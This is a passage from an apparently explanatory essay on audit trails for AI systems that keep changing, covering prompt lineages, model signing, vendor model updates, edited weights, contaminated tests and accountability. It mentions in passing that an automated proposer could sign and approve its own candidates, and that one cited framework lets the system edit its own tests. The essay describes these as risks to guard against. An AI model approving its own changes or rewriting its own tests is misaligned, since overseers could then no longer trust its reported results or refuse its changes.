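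A signature is also trustworthy only if access to the key is controlled. A proposer that can call the signing program can approve its own candidates, so the shop should keep the key, like the test questions, out of the proposer's reach.

Model signing applies the same method to weights. A program calculates a hash for every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The user can then detect a swapped or damaged file, but cannot tell from the signature what data the model was trained on or how it behaves. A business that rents a model over the internet never receives the files, so it cannot check them.

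### A candidate with two parents

Suppose the shop runs two searches from version 14. One leads to version 16 and then 17, with a new paragraph on returns. The other leads to version 18, with a new paragraph on gift cards. Version 19 merges 17 and 18, much as GEPA merges prompts.

The record for 19 should list both parents, their common ancestor and the rule for resolving conflicts. If the form has room for only one parent, say 17, the origin of the gift card paragraph is lost. When that paragraph causes a problem, the engineer won't find the test it passed. Git can store several parents for one change, but Agent Trace leaves the handling of merges to each tool.

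The parents' test results don't carry over to the child either, so it needs its own test against the version in use. The gate tested the new returns paragraph with the old gift card paragraph, and the new gift card paragraph with the old returns paragraph. If one parent gained four right answers and the other gained three, the child might gain seven, or it might do worse than both because the new paragraphs contradict each other.

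### A hosted model that changes under the same name

If a vendor updates the model behind the assistant without changing the model's name, the shop's graph still shows version 14 in service, with the right hash, even though customers now get different answers.

Akhtyamov distinguishes between auditing a change and reproducing behaviour. A log can prove exactly which prompt the shop deployed, but the same prompt can produce different replies if the vendor changes the model, if the model's randomness settings change, if a tool returns different data, or if the documents the assistant searches change. Akhtyamov's simulation used no language model, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

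Besides asking for a fixed model version, the shop can fix the settings and store the tools' replies, as Akhtyamov recommends. The shop will catch an update with its regular standard questions only if it sends enough of them. Suppose an update changes 2% of answers and the shop sends 50 standard questions a night. The chance that at least one answer changes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 200 questions it is about 98%. This assumes the answers otherwise stay the same from night to night. If they vary, the shop has to compare error rates, and small changes become much harder to detect.

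When the shop detects a model update, it should add a new node to the graph with the same prompt and the new model. The vendor proposed the change, and nobody at the shop approved it. Version 14's score of 158 came from the earlier combination of prompt and model, so the shop has to run the test again.

Rollback has the same limit. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the engineer can restore the text of version 14 but not the behaviour that the head of support approved.

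### Edited weights

When a child model has new weights, the difference from its parent is a list of billions of numbers. Akhtyamov argues that such a change can't be broken down into named edits for a supervisor to review. This is true of ordinary training.

Some weight changes can be described briefly, such as the edits in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, each of which was made with a few lines of code. The record can include that code and the hashes of the parent and child weights. An engineer can then apply the code to the parent and check whether the result has the child's hash. A match shows that the code produced the child's weights, but it doesn't show what else the edit affected.

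This check often fails for a full training run even when nobody has done anything wrong, because small differences in the order of calculations can change the weights slightly. The engineer can then only retrain and see whether the two models score about the same.

The record should show how the child's behaviour differs from the parent's, because the change itself can't be read directly. It should include their paired results on a broad set of tests and the answers that changed most. This will miss anything the tests don't cover, so the team should keep the parent's weights and run any new tests on both models.

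### When an ancestor's test was contaminated

Version 16 passed its test, but suppose the shop discovers that some of the questions came from conversations the proposer had read. The result for 16 is worthless, and the shop has to work out which later versions this affects. The table continues the example of the two searches and adds version 20, made from version 18.

| Version | Parents | Test that accepted it |
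|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | Contaminated, against 14 |
| 17 | 16 | Clean, against 16 |
| 18 | 14 | Clean, against 14 |
| 19 | 17 and 18 | Clean, against 17 |
| 20 | 18 | Clean, against 18 |

Versions 17 and 19 passed clean tests, but those tests showed only that 17 was better than 16 and that 19 was better than 17. If 16 was much worse than 14, both of its descendants might be too. Versions 18 and 20 are unaffected, because every comparison between them and version 14 was clean.

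The shop doesn't have to repeat every test. If version 19 is in use, the shop can compare it on new questions with 20, the latest version with a clean history. If 19 does better, it can stay in service, and its descendants are cleared too. Otherwise, the shop can switch to 20. Version 19 could still do better while containing a harmful sentence from 16, so it's worth also testing 19 without that sentence.

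The shop may also have rejected good prompts because of the contaminated test, and it can retest any it kept. A leaked answer can spread without a parent link, because a proposer that reads version 16 can copy a sentence from it into an edit of version 20. The engineer should therefore search all later prompts for the leaked text as well as following the parent links.

The graph is less useful when the fault affects every version. Zhang and colleagues think the training data of the language models they used probably included SWE-bench, the benchmark they used to select their coding agents. If so, the first agent had the same advantage as its descendants, and there is no unaffected ancestor to compare them with. They also tested the best agent from the SWE-bench search on Polyglot, a benchmark they hadn't used to select it. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, while the first agent solved 14.2%.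 Together, the edits therefore improved the agent on other tasks too, but this comparison can't show which edits helped.

### Does a full lineage make a change accountable?

Lin and colleagues propose to log every update with its full provenance, to allow audits, rollback and human oversight. It's tempting to conclude that a company with such a log is accountable for its changes. That would follow if:

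1. the record covers every change that reached users;
2. the entries are true;
3. someone can understand them;
4. they identify a person who could have refused the change;
5. someone has to answer for the harm.

A company can largely ensure that the record is complete by deploying only recorded versions, as Akhtyamov's gate does, but the record can still miss changes by outside vendors. Signatures and chained hashes protect entries from later alteration, but they don't prevent someone from signing a false entry. In Lin and colleagues' proposed framework, the system can edit its own tests, so "passed all tests" means little unless the record includes the version of the tests and who last changed them.

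An engineer can explain a launch without reading the whole record of changes. YouTube's system runs about 100 experiments a week, but the engineer only has to follow the path back from the launched version. A strict promotion gate keeps this path short. The entries are harder to understand when the change is a new set of weights.

The record of a change often doesn't name anyone who could have refused it. Akhtyamov's log lists the gate as the party that deployed each change, but a gate can't be held responsible. GitLab links every action by an agent to the person who requested it, and both the agent and the person need permission. This is better, but the person who requested a change may never have read it. For the instruction files that steer its own coding agents, GitLab also requires approval from a named responsible individual.

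Even with a perfect record, whether anyone has to answer for the harm depends on the company's rules, its contracts and the law. Taking responsibility also doesn't always require a record. The shop can accept late returns from its Norwegian customers on the day of the first complaint, before anyone knows which edit was at fault. It can then use the rollout dates to work out who else got the wrong deadline, and write to the customers who never complained.
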